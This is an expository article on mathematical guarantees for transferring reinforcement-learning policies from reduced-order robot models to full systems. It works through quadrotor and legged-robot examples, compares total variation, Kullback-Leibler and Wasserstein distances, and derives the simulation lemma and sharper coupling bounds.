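# Sim-to-real transfer guarantees for reinforcement-learning policies trained on reduced-order models

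## Training on a simplified model and deploying on the full system

Reinforcement learning methods find a control rule by trial and error. A computer tries actions, records a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the rule towards the actions that led to higher rewards. For robots, most of this happens in simulation because physical trials are slow and can break the machine. But simulating every joint, motor and ground contact can be slow too, and learning may take millions of simulated steps. Engineers therefore often train on a reduced-order model (reduced model for short), which keeps only some of the system's state variables, and then run the learned rule on the full system, whose dynamics differ. A transfer guarantee is a mathematical limit on how much performance or safety can be lost in moving from the reduced model to the full system.

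### The decision problem

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in a state s (positions and velocities, say), the controller applies an action a, and the system moves to a new state s′. The transition kernel P(s′ | s, a) is the rule that gives the probability distribution of the next state for each current state and action. The word "Markov" means that the current state and action suffice for this, and the earlier history adds nothing. A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability distribution over actions, and a reward function r(s, a) scores each step. The standard objective, which Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also adopt, is the expected discounted return:

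J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(s(t), a(t)) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here E is the average over all runs the policy can produce, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It sets a time scale of 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.995 and steps of 0.05 seconds, the time scale is 200 steps, or 10 seconds, and a reward that far ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

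*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) defines safety using a safe set of states, a finite horizon of T steps and a tolerance δ. The state must stay in the safe set at every step up to T with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon has to be finite because even a small constant risk per step accumulates. If the chance of leaving the safe set is one in 10,000 at each step, nearly 10% of runs will leave it within 1,000 steps, and almost all will eventually.

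Learning algorithms cope better with sums than with conditions on every step, so the same paper trains on a constrained problem. Each step outside the safe set costs c = 1, each step inside costs nothing, and the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to E[ Σ c(s(t)) ] ≤ δ, the cost summed over t = 0, …, T.

A run that leaves the safe set has a total cost of at least 1, so the probability of leaving cannot exceed the expected cost, and a budget of δ guarantees a safety probability of at least 1 − δ. However, the budget can also exclude policies that meet this safety probability. A policy that leaves the set in 1% of runs and then stays out for 100 steps has an expected cost of 1, so a budget of 0.025 excludes it even though it fails in fewer than 2.5% of runs. A budget on the *share* of unsafe steps has the opposite, more dangerous flaw of admitting policies that fail too often. With a 2.5% budget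 and 200-step runs, a policy can spend five steps outside the safe set in every run.

### What a reduced model leaves out

Chen, Hu and Posa (2023), in *Beyond Inverted Pendulums*, define a reduced-order model by two functions. An embedding computes a few coordinates from the robot's full configuration, and a second function gives the acceleration of those coordinates. They test on Cassie, a two-legged robot with 10 motors, whose full state has 23 configuration coordinates and 22 velocities. The common reduced models of walking keep only the three-dimensional position and velocity of the centre of mass relative to the foot on the ground. The linear inverted pendulum sets the vertical acceleration of the centre of mass to zero, which keeps it moving in a plane. The spring-loaded inverted pendulum treats it as a mass on a spring. Many of these models have massless legs, which touch down without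 impact. A real foot has mass, so it would have to arrive at zero speed to avoid an impact.

Simplifying the model makes both planning and training faster. On a laptop, the planner that Chen, Hu and Posa built on a reduced model took about 6 milliseconds to plan two footsteps, while similar code took tens of seconds to plan one footstep with a nearly complete model of Cassie. In *GLiDE*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2021) trained walking policies for four-legged robots in 1 to 2 hours, using a single rigid body with massless legs as the model. They list 3 to 8 hours for full-physics methods of the time, but the comparison is rough because those methods were run on other people's robots and computers. The *GLiDE* model has no joint or torque limits, so a policy trained on it can command motions that the motors cannot produce.

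Some reinforcement learning with reduced models involves no transfer of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reduced-order Models of Legged Robots*, Chen, Bui and Posa (2023) use learning to improve the reduced model itself. They adjust 90 parameters of the centre-of-mass dynamics inside Cassie's planner, and every trial runs that planner on a detailed simulation of the robot. The return used for learning comes from the detailed simulation, so there is no transfer from reduced to detailed model for a theorem to bound. The guarantees discussed here are for training like that of Xie and colleagues, where the policy encounters the omitted physics only after training.

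A policy trained on a reduced-order model usually cannot drive the machine directly. Xie and colleagues' policy outputs a desired acceleration of the body. An optimisation step converts this into forces at the feet, and the geometry of the legs determines the corresponding motor torques. The inner loop is the low-level controller that makes the states omitted from the reduced model follow the policy's references, and much of the theory depends on how well it tracks them.

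### The quadrotor equations

A quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane is the simplest example with all of these parts. It can accelerate sideways only by tilting, and tilting takes time. The reduced model ignores this delay by treating the pitch angle as a command that takes effect immediately. The table gives both systems in discrete time, following Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain. The full system here is a detailed simulator, not hardware.

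| | Reduced model | Full system (simulator) |
|---|---|---|
| State | positions p_x, p_z; velocities v_x, v_z | the same four, plus pitch θ and pitch rate q |
| Output of the policy | thrust F, pitch reference θ_ref | the same |
| Horizontal velocity | v_x(t+1) = v_x(t) + Δt · (F(t)/m) · sin θ_ref(t) | v_x(t+1) = v_x(t) + Δt · (F(t)/m) · sin θ(t) |
| Vertical velocity | v_z(t+1) = v_z(t) + Δt · ((F(t)/m) · cos θ_ref(t) − g) | v_z(t+1) = v_z(t) + Δt · ((F(t)/m) · cos θ(t) − g) |
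| Positions | p(t+1) = p(t) + Δt · v(t+1), for x and z | the same |
| Pitch | none | q(t+1) = q(t) + Δt · M(t)/J; θ(t+1) = θ(t) + Δt · q(t+1) |

The constants are m = 1 kg, g = 9.81 m/s², Δt = 0.05 s and J = 0.02 kg·m², so a thrust of 9.81 newtons holds the vehicle at hover. The inner loop sets the pitching moment by a proportional-derivative law,

M = −K_p (θ − θ_ref) − K_d (q − q_ref), with K_p = Jω² and K_d = 2Jζω,

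where q_ref is an estimate of how fast the reference is changing, ω is the natural frequency of the loop (how quickly it reacts) and ζ its damping ratio (how little it oscillates). An earlier paper, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2024), in *Transfer Learning for a Class of Cascade Dynamical Systems*, uses a simpler full system with no pitch rate, in which the pitch closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its reference at each step:

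θ(t+1) = e^(−KΔt) · θ(t) + (1 − e^(−KΔt)) · θ_ref(t).

The size of the mismatch is easy to compute in the simpler version. Suppose the vehicle is hovering level and the policy commands a pitch of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and holds it. In the reduced model, the vehicle gains 0.097 m/s of horizontal speed in the first step. In the full simulator it gains none, because the pitch is still zero. With a fast inner loop (K = 60 per second), the pitch moves 95% of the way to the commanded value in one step, and the full vehicle ends up about 0.10 m/s slower than the reduced one. With K = 2, the pitch covers under 10% of the remaining distance per step, and the full vehicle ends up about 1.0 m/s slower. A real policy would observe the lower speed and partly correct for it, but the effect never occurred in training.

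The equations also show that the four retained variables do not determine the full vehicle's next state. Two full vehicles with identical positions, velocities and commands will move differently if their pitch angles differ. Lin and Sun describe the same effect for a robot that walks on snow and on dry ground, where the same observed state leads to different transitions because the friction differs. In their formulation, the simulator and reality share one state space but have different kernels. With a reduced model the state spaces differ as well, so any comparison of the two kernels has to average over the omitted variables or keep track of them.

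### Two gaps between the model and the machine

The phrase "sim-to-real gap" often covers two discrepancies. The first is between the reduced model and a detailed model, and it can be bounded mathematically because both models are sets of equations. The second is between the detailed model and the hardware, and it can be found only by measurement because nobody has the hardware's equations.

In *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) crossed both gaps at once. They trained policies on a rigid body with massless legs and ran them, without further training, on a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The trotting policy kept the robot upright, but its forward speed had a root-mean-square error of 0.53 m/s at a commanded 1.0 m/s, compared with 0.28 m/s for a policy they had trained further in a detailed simulation. The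 backflip succeeded in the reduced model, but the physical robot rotated too little and landed on its back. Extending the robot's legs increases its resistance to rotation, an effect the reduced model omits because its legs are massless. The failure therefore comes from the gap between the reduced and detailed models, and anyone who knew the masses of the legs could have computed it in advance.

Kang and colleagues also brought the detailed simulation closer to the robot by adding rotor inertia, delays in sensors and motor commands, and realistic actuator behaviour. During training, they randomly varied friction, motor strength and sensor noise. These changes address only the discrepancies that someone had thought of. No equation gives the size of the remaining mismatch, and the policy trained this way still failed one backflip in ten.

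The drop from 0.53 to 0.28 m/s does not measure the part of the error due to the reduced model, because the two figures come from different policies. Separating the sources of error cleanly would require testing one policy on all three systems. Chen, Hu and Posa came close by measuring the torque cost of Cassie's walking with the same reduced models in trajectory optimisation, in simulation and on the real robot. Costs were higher on the robot than in simulation, and they suggest this may be because errors in the full model made the motors work harder to track the plan. However, the controller was not quite the same, since the real robot needed an extra phase with both feet on the ground to stay stable.

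For the return J of a fixed policy π, the two gaps add up at worst:

|J_hardware(π) − J_reduced(π)| ≤ |J_detailed(π) − J_reduced(π)| + |J_hardware(π) − J_detailed(π)|.

A theorem relating two sets of equations bounds the gap between the reduced and detailed models, but not the gap between the detailed model and the physical system. This limitation applies to both quadrotor papers by Rabiei and colleagues, since their full system is a simulator.

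### What a guarantee may bound

R denotes the reduced model and F the full system, which may be a simulator or hardware. Guarantees most commonly target the transfer gap in return, |J_F(π) − J_R(π)|, which is the absolute difference between policy π's returns on the two systems. A small gap means that the reduced model predicts the policy's performance well, but that performance may still be poor. For example, a quadrotor policy that only hovers can have a transfer gap of zero.

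The shortfall is the return lost on the full system F by training on the reduced model R, or J_F(π_F) − J_F(π_R), where π_F is the best policy for F and π_R the best for R. A bound on the transfer gap also bounds the shortfall if it holds for both policies. Suppose each policy's return differs by at most η between the systems. Then π_F's return on F is at most η higher than its return on R, π_F cannot beat π_R on R, and π_R loses at most η when it moves to F. The shortfall is therefore at most 2η. The argument covers only policies that can run on both systems. A policy that reads the true pitch angle cannot run on a model without pitch, and it may outperform π_R on F by more than 2η.

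Experiments can roughly measure the shortfall. Xie and colleagues trained a second set of policies, with the same inputs and outputs, directly on a full simulation of their robot. These performed similarly in most tests, which suggests that the shortfall is small within that class of policies. Chen, Bui and Posa replaced the inverted pendulum in the Cassie robot's planner with their learned model. This cut the torque cost in simulation by up to 21% and enlarged the range of slopes and stride lengths that the robot could manage by up to 49%. On the tasks with the largest savings, the pendulum had therefore been at least that far from the best available model, although the robot walked well with it.

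The relevant quantity for a safety certificate is the transfer gap in safety, which is the difference between the two systems in the probability that the state stays in the safe set throughout the run. Rabiei and colleagues observe that accumulated costs degrade gradually under a mismatch in dynamics, but strict safety may not. Their quadrotor task illustrates this. The goal is the point (9, 9), in metres, and the safe set is p_x ≤ 9, so the goal lies exactly on the boundary. Each step earns minus the squared distance to the goal divided by 100, plus a bonus of 10 within 0.1 metres of the goal. If the vehicle hovers exactly at the goal for 200 steps in the reduced model but one centimetre further to the right in the full simulator, the undiscounted return falls from 2,000 by 200 × 0.01²/100 = 0.0002, or one part in ten million, while the probability of staying safe falls from 1 to 0.

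A large penalty on the crossing would make it show up in the return, and the 2024 quadrotor paper subtracts 5,000 whenever the vehicle leaves its flight area. This helps with training but much less with a guarantee, because the paper's bound on the return grows in proportion to the largest possible reward or penalty. A penalty large enough to make a crossing visible therefore also loosens the bound meant for detecting it.

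## Measuring the distance between two transition kernels

For a given state s and action a, the reduced model and the full system each assign a probability distribution to the next state, and the one-step error is the distance between those two distributions. Gibbs and Su (2002) compare ten such distances in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* and show that a sequence of distributions can approach its limit under one distance while staying as far from it as possible under another. A one-step error therefore means little unless the distance is specified.

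For example, one step after the hovering quadrotor's policy commands a pitch of 0.2 radians, the vehicle is about 0.1 m/s faster in the reduced model than in the full simulator. If gusts add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the velocity in both systems, the next velocity in each system follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and the two means differ by m = 0.1 m/s.

Several of the distances use a coupling, which is a way of generating two random quantities together that preserves each one's distribution. One coupling of the two quadrotors applies the same gust to both, so their velocities always differ by exactly 0.1 m/s. Another applies an independent gust to each, so the difference varies from run to run. Each quadrotor's velocity has the same distribution under both couplings.

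### Four distances and their formulas

Let P be the full system's next-state distribution, with density p, and let Q be the reduced model's, with density q. X is drawn from P, Y is drawn from Q, and d(x, y) is the distance between states x and y.

**Total variation distance** is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ ∫ |p − q| = min Pr(X ≠ Y).

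The last minimum runs over all couplings. A total variation distance of 0.1 means that some coupling makes the two next states equal in 90% of runs, and that no coupling makes them equal more often. Madras and Sezer (2010), in *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence*, also write this distance as one minus the area that lies under both density curves. The best coupling draws one next state for both systems with probability equal to that shared area.

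**Kullback-Leibler divergence** is the average, over states drawn from P, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p log(p/q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) ranges from 0 to infinity, and is infinite whenever P gives positive probability to states that Q rules out. It has no coupling form. It is not a true distance, because swapping P and Q can change its value and it does not satisfy the triangle inequality. It is popular because fitting a probabilistic model to data by maximum likelihood amounts to minimising it.

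**Wasserstein-1 distance** is the least average distance between X and Y that a coupling can achieve:

W₁(P, Q) = min E[d(X, Y)].

For a single variable, the Wasserstein-1 distance equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. It has the units of the state, here metres per second.

**Wasserstein-∞ distance** replaces the average by the worst case:

W∞(P, Q) = min over couplings of the largest value that d(X, Y) can take.

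If the distance equals r, some coupling keeps the two next states within r of each other with probability 1.

For the two quadrotors, the shared gust keeps the velocities exactly m apart, so neither Wasserstein distance can exceed m. The mean velocity difference is m under every coupling, so neither distance can be smaller. Both therefore equal m, whatever σ is. This agreement depends on the two standard deviations being equal. Two Gaussians with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.11 m/s have a Wasserstein-1 distance of only 0.008 m/s, but their Wasserstein-∞ distance is infinite because the gap between matching points grows without limit in the tails. The Wasserstein-∞ distance is therefore useful mainly when the disturbances are bounded.

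### What happens when the noise shrinks

The total variation distance between the two Gaussians has a simple formula, and *Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) contains a short proof. The two densities cross halfway between the means, so the event with the largest difference in probability is "the velocity lies below the midpoint". Its probability is Φ(m/2σ) for the slower vehicle and 1 − Φ(m/2σ) for the faster one, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Subtracting gives

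TV = 2Φ(m/2σ) − 1 ≤ m/(σ√(2π)).

The upper bound holds because the slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π). It is almost exact when m is small compared with σ.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the pair is m²/(2σ²). Pinsker's inequality converts it into a bound on total variation:

TV ≤ √(KL/2),

which here comes to m/(2σ), about 25% more than the direct bound. The table gives the values for m = 0.1 m/s.

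| σ (m/s) | Total variation | Bound m/(σ√(2π)) | KL divergence | Pinsker's bound | W₁ and W∞ (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | above 0.999 | 4.0 | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.1 |

Pinsker's bound is vacuous once the KL divergence reaches 2, because the bound is then at least 1 and total variation never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), gives a bound below 1 for any finite divergence, but at a divergence of 2 that bound is already 0.93.

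The last row of the table matters most for robotics, where many simulators contain no noise. Without noise, each model predicts a single next state. If two models' predictions differ at all, even by a micrometre per second, the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum. The Wasserstein-1 distance between them is the distance between the two predicted states.

In both quadrotor papers, Rabiei and colleagues assume that changing the pitch in the reduced model moves its next-state distribution by at most L times the change, measured in total variation. They justify this by pointing to systems with Gaussian noise, but the equations printed for their quadrotor have no noise term. The distance therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as two pitch angles differ, and no finite L can satisfy the assumption for arbitrarily small changes. If gusts with σ = 0.1 m/s acted on both velocity components,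 L would be about 2 per radian at hover thrust, and with σ = 0.01 m/s it would be about 20. The transfer still worked despite the distance of 1. With a fast, well-damped inner loop, none of the 100 test runs in the 2026 paper left the safe set.

Kullback-Leibler divergence has the same weakness in a worse form, since it becomes infinite when the two distributions share no possible outcomes. For this reason, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data*, reject it as a measure of the gap between two environments and estimate a Wasserstein distance instead. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same advantage of Wasserstein distance over both total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is that it still measures similarity properly in such cases.

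### Test functions and the guarantees they allow

It would be wrong to conclude that Wasserstein-1 is simply the better distance. What a guarantee needs is a limit on how much some expected value changes between the systems, such as an expected reward or the probability of staying safe. Both distances can be written as the largest such change over a class of test functions h:

TV(P, Q) = max |E h(X) − E h(Y)| over all h whose largest and smallest values differ by at most 1;

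W₁(P, Q) = max |E h(X) − E h(Y)| over all h with |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

The functions in the Wasserstein class have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, meaning that the output never changes by more than the input does. Any other function can be rescaled to fit, which gives two bounds:

|E h(X) − E h(Y)| ≤ span(h) · TV(P, Q) and |E h(X) − E h(Y)| ≤ Lip(h) · W₁(P, Q),

where span(h) is the largest value of h minus the smallest, and Lip(h) is its Lipschitz constant. Couplings show why. Under the best coupling for total variation, h(X) and h(Y) can differ only in runs where X ≠ Y, and then by at most span(h). Under the best coupling for Wasserstein-1, they differ by at most Lip(h) times d(X, Y).

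In *Model approximation* (2024), a set of lecture notes on bounds for sim-to-real transfer, h is the value function, which gives the expected return from each state. A total variation bound then needs only the span of the value function, which is finite whenever rewards are bounded. A Wasserstein bound needs the value function to be Lipschitz, a much stronger condition. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) gives a Wasserstein bound on optimal costs, with a Lipschitz constant multiplying the Wasserstein-1 distance between the kernels.

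For safety, h equals 1 inside the safe set and 0 outside. Its span is 1, so a one-step error of ε in total variation changes the probability that the next state is safe by at most ε. But h has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps at the boundary, so even a small Wasserstein-1 error does not bound the change in this probability without further information on how close the state comes to the boundary.

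The quadrotor in the earlier example hovers exactly on the edge of its safe set in the reduced model and one centimetre outside it in the full simulator. The total variation distance between the two positions is 1, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.01 m. The total variation bound is tight for safety, because the probability of being safe falls from 1 to 0. It is too loose to be useful for the part of the reward that depends on the squared distance to the goal. On a 10-metre square, that part has a span of 1.62, so the total variation bound allows a change of 1.62 per step. The slope of that part is at most about 0.25 per metre, so the Wasserstein bound allows 0.0025. The true change is 0.000001. The bonus for being near the goal makes the reward jump, so the full reward has no finite Lipschitz constant and the Wasserstein bound does not apply to it.

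Wasserstein distances also depend on how distance between states is measured. A quadrotor's state includes both position and velocity, so measuring that distance requires deciding how many metres count as much as one metre per second. Total variation doesn't require a distance between states, and bisimulation metrics avoid an arbitrary choice by deriving it from the states' rewards and transitions.

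Definitions of total variation can differ by a factor of two, so the convention needs checking in every paper. Gibbs and Su note that some authors use twice their definition. *MOPO* (2020), a paper on learning policies from recorded data, equates the largest difference in the probability of an event with the largest difference in expectation over functions between −1 and 1, although the second quantity is twice the first. In the two quadrotor papers, the earlier bound of Rabiei and colleagues multiplies the tracking error by L/2 in a step where the later one multiplies it by L, so a value of L cannot be copied from one to the other. A factor-of-two error can mean that the certified limit on failure probability is 6% when the correct limit is 12%.

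### Converting one distance into the other

On a bounded state space with diameter D (the largest distance between any two states), total variation controls Wasserstein-1:

W₁ ≤ D · TV.

Two states are at most D apart, so the average distance between them cannot exceed D times the probability that they differ. For positions in a 10-metre square, D is 14.1 m, and a total variation distance of 0.01 limits the Wasserstein-1 distance to 0.14 m. The bound must cover the case where the vehicle lands in the opposite corner in 1% of runs.

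The inequality may not hold when the state space is unbounded. Madras and Sezer give the example of a distribution that puts probability 1/n on the number n and the rest on zero. As n grows, its total variation distance from the distribution that is always zero goes to zero, while the Wasserstein-1 distance stays at 1. A rare but violent event, such as a foot slipping, similarly adds little to the total variation distance but much more to the Wasserstein-1 distance.

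Going from Wasserstein-1 back to total variation is harder. Gibbs and Su prove a reverse inequality only for finite state spaces, where the smallest distance d_min between two different states is positive:

TV ≤ W₁/d_min.

On a grid with a spacing of 1 cm, a Wasserstein-1 distance of 1 mm limits total variation to 0.1. Refining the grid tenfold raises the limit to 1, which is uninformative because total variation can never exceed 1. Continuous space has no such inequality. Madras and Sezer compare the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with the density 1 + sin(2πnx). As n grows, the ripples become finer and the Wasserstein-1 distance falls as 1/(2πn), but the total variation distance stays at 1/π, or about 0.32.

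*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) includes the result that Wasserstein-1 does bound total variation after both distributions are smoothed with sufficiently smooth noise. For a single variable and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the bound follows from the formula for two Gaussians. Applying m/(σ√(2π)) to each coupled pair of points, where m is the distance between them, and averaging gives TV ≤ w/(σ√(2π)), where w is the Wasserstein-1 distance before the noise is added. If w is 1 cm and σ is 10 cm, the total variation is at most 0.04. The noise must be present in the physical system, or the designer must inject it there, because noise added only in the calculation gives a correct bound for a different system from the one that will be deployed.

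### Maximum error and average error

A kernel contains one distribution for each state and action, so comparing two kernels gives many distances, which a bound on the whole system must reduce to one number. Rabiei and colleagues take the maximum over all retained states, actions and references, and the lecture notes take it over all states and actions. The maximum is useful because it covers every policy, including those not yet trained, but a single point with a large distance can determine it, even if no sensible policy would reach that point.

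For the 2024 quadrotor, the maximum one-step velocity error can be much larger than the average. Its references range over ±22.5 degrees, and its thrust stays within 1 newton of hover. The error is largest, at 0.41 m/s, when the pitch is at one extreme, its reference is at the other, and the thrust is at its maximum. In gentle flight, the pitch might lag its reference by only 0.02 radians, which gives an error of about 0.01 m/s. A policy that flies gently in 99% of steps and reaches that worst case in the other 1% has an average error of 0.014 m/s, roughly one-thirtieth of the maximum.

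For total variation, it is enough to average the error over the states that the policy visits *in the reduced model*. If the two runs are coupled so that they coincide for as long as possible, the full system visits the same states as the reduced model until they first differ, so errors elsewhere don't affect when they separate. The proof in the 2026 quadrotor paper first derives an average over the histories of the full system, then replaces it with the maximum. Keeping the average would have given a tighter bound, but it would have required knowing the error along those histories, and estimating that error from samples is a separate problem.

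An average also applies to only one policy. Further training may move the policy towards states where the reduced model is poor, perhaps because the model's errors make the rewards there look high. Kong and colleagues quote a bound that averages total variation over recorded states and actions, and it needs an extra term for the difference between the new policy and the one that generated the recordings. Their own theorem on collecting data instead uses the largest Wasserstein-2 distance over all states and actions (Wasserstein-2 is based on the mean squared distance).

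When the state space is unbounded, the maximum error may not exist. For example, if one model removes 5% of the speed at each step and the other removes 6%, the error is 1% of the speed, which has no upper limit. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, handle such cases by dividing the error at each state by a weight that grows with the state. With a weight of one plus the speed, the weighted error in this example stays below 0.01 everywhere. The method requires the policies concerned to limit how fast the expected weight grows, so that its maximum growth factor per step, multiplied by the discount factor γ, is less than 1.

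### Comparing models with different state variables

All four distances require two distributions over the same variables, but the reduced quadrotor has four state variables and the full one has six. One must first project the full system's next state onto the shared variables by dropping the pitch and pitch rate. This projection cannot increase total variation because, as Madras and Sezer prove in a more general form, applying the same function to two random states leaves them equal wherever they were equal before. It also cannot increase Wasserstein-1, provided that dropping variables never makes two states further apart.

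The full kernel also takes the *current* pitch as an input, so projecting the next state is not enough. Taking the worst case over all possible pitch angles is safe but pessimistic. Rabiei and colleagues instead average over them, weighting each inner state by its probability at time t. The resulting kernel changes with time even though the physics does not, because the pitch starts level and then follows the references. Suppose half of the vehicles have reached a commanded pitch of 0.2 radians and half are still level. Without noise, the averaged kernel is at total variation distance 0.5 from the reduced one and at Wasserstein-1 distance 0.05 m/s. For the level vehicles alone, the distances are 1 and 0.1 m/s. If the pitch angles follow a continuous distribution, the total variation distance is 1 again, because the averaged kernel gives probability zero to the one velocity that the reduced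 model predicts.

The choice of weights also matters. Rabiei and colleagues use the same weights for every position and velocity, but pitch and velocity are related, since a vehicle moving quickly to the right has probably been tilted that way. Suppose, in a simpler case, that a steady wind changes the full vehicle's velocity by 0.1 m/s at every step, always to the left or always to the right, with equal probability. The reduced model draws the direction afresh at each step. Averaged over the wind with fixed weights, the two kernels are identical at every state, so every distance between them is zero. But after 100 steps, the full vehicle's velocity has changed by 10 m/s and the reduced model's typically by about 1 m/s. If the weights instead depend on the current velocity, from which the wind's direction can be inferred after one step, the total variation distance along the full vehicle's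 path is 0.5 from the second step onwards.

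## From one-step error to error over a whole run

A policy runs for hundreds or thousands of steps, and the full system can depart from the reduced model at any of them. The simulation lemma bounds the total effect of these departures on the return. It goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which studied how many actions a learner must take before it can act almost optimally. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) says the lemma originally related the error in a policy's estimated return to how often the learner had tried each action in each state. The original version limited the error in each transition probability separately, whereas later versions limit the distance between whole next-state distributions. The difference matters when there are many states, because errors of only 0.00001 in each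 of 1,000 next-state probabilities can add up to a total variation distance of 0.005.

### The simulation lemma

Suppose that one policy π runs on both systems from the same starting state. Both systems pay the same reward, between 0 and R, for the same state and action, and the one-step error in total variation is at most ε everywhere. Then

|J_F(π) − J_R(π)| ≤ γεR/(1 − γ)².

To prove this, let V_F(s) and V_R(s) be the policy's expected returns from state s on the full system and on the reduced model. Each equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state s′. The immediate rewards cancel when one return is subtracted from the other, which leaves

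V_F(s) − V_R(s) = γ(E_F[V_R(s′)] − E_R[V_R(s′)]) + γE_F[V_F(s′) − V_R(s′)],

where E_F and E_R average over the next state in each system. The first bracket compares averages of one function under two distributions. That function lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so the bracket is at most εR/(1 − γ). The last term is the original difference one step later. If D is the largest difference at any state, then D ≤ γεR/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much a single wrong step can cost, and the other reflects how many steps can go wrong.

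Substituting the equation into itself at every later step, instead of bounding it, gives an exact formula:

J_F(π) − J_R(π) = Σ γᵗ⁺¹ E[Δ(s(t))], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Δ(s) is the first bracket above, and the average runs over the states that the full system visits. Lecture slides by Jamieson give the same identity with the two systems exchanged, so that the average runs over the reduced model's visits but Δ contains V_F. Each version therefore needs something from the full system, either its visits or its value function. A bound can avoid both, because the weights γᵗ⁺¹ add up to γ/(1 − γ) wherever the visits fall:

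|J_F(π) − J_R(π)| ≤ γε · span(V_R)/(1 − γ).

The span of V_R is the reduced model's highest expected return minus its lowest, and it can be estimated from training in the reduced model. *Model approximation* proves that either system's value function may be used here, whichever gives the smaller result.

With a reduced model, "state" in these formulas means the retained variables, and ε must bound the error in the full system's next retained state given the whole history of those variables. Bounding an error computed with fixed weights on the omitted variables is not enough. In the earlier steady-wind example, that error was zero at every state, yet the full vehicle's velocity changed by 10 m/s over 100 steps.

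### How long the two runs stay identical

The lemma is loose when ε is not very small, because its proof charges for a fresh error at every step, even after the two runs have already separated. A coupling counts only the first separation. Start both systems in the same state and apply the same action. The best coupling for total variation makes the next states equal with probability at least 1 − ε. Repeating this for as long as the states agree keeps the two runs identical for t steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. The rewards at step t can differ only if the runs have separated, and then by at most R, so

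|J_F(π) − J_R(π)| ≤ Σ γᵗR(1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ) = γεR/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))).

Lobel and Parr prove the same formula without couplings, by tracking the overlap between the two state distributions. They measure the one-step error by the L1 distance, which is 2ε, so their formula uses half that distance. They also show that the older argument gives too large a bound because it lets the distance between the state distributions grow in proportion to t without limit, although total variation can never exceed 1.

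For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the lemma gives a bound of 99 and the sharper form gives 49.7. The trivial bound is 100, since every return lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ). The table covers other values of ε for the same γ and R.

| One-step error ε | Simulation lemma | Sharper form | Trivial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |
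| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 | 100 |

The two bounds agree when ε is far below 1 − γ. At ε = (1 − γ)/γ, just over 0.01 here, the lemma becomes vacuous and the sharper form equals half the trivial bound. Above this value, the sharper form is still correct but is of little use to the designer. The quadrotor's ε is well above it. With gusts of 0.1 m/s, the velocity error of 0.01 m/s in gentle flight corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.04. If that were the largest error anywhere, the sharper form with γ = 0.995 would allow a transfer gap of 178 out of a possible 200.

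This bound is the tightest possible using only γ, ε and R. Lobel and Parr prove this with two states, which can represent a robot standing (reward 1) and lying on the ground (reward 0). In one system, the robot never changes state. In the other, a standing robot falls with probability ε at each step and never gets up. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the return from standing is 1/(1 − γ) = 100 in the first system and 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) = 50.3 in the second. The difference equals the bound exactly. The chance of falling lowers the effective discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε).

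Now suppose that in both systems a fallen robot stands up with probability 0.1 at each step. The true gap is then 8.3. The sharper form still gives 49.7 because it has no term for recovery, but the bound based on span(V_R) gives 9.1, because a fall now lowers the value in the reduced model by only 9.2 instead of 100. A designer who knows the span can therefore get a much tighter bound than the sharper form, which is optimal when the span is unknown.

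The rewards may also differ between the systems, for example because the reduced model leaves out the energy the inner loop uses. If they differ by at most ρ, the older argument adds ρ/(1 − γ) to the bound. Lobel and Parr count this error only until the runs separate, since the worst case after separation already covers it. With ρ = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, their bound rises from 49.7 to 54.8, an increase of about 5, compared with 10 under the older argument.

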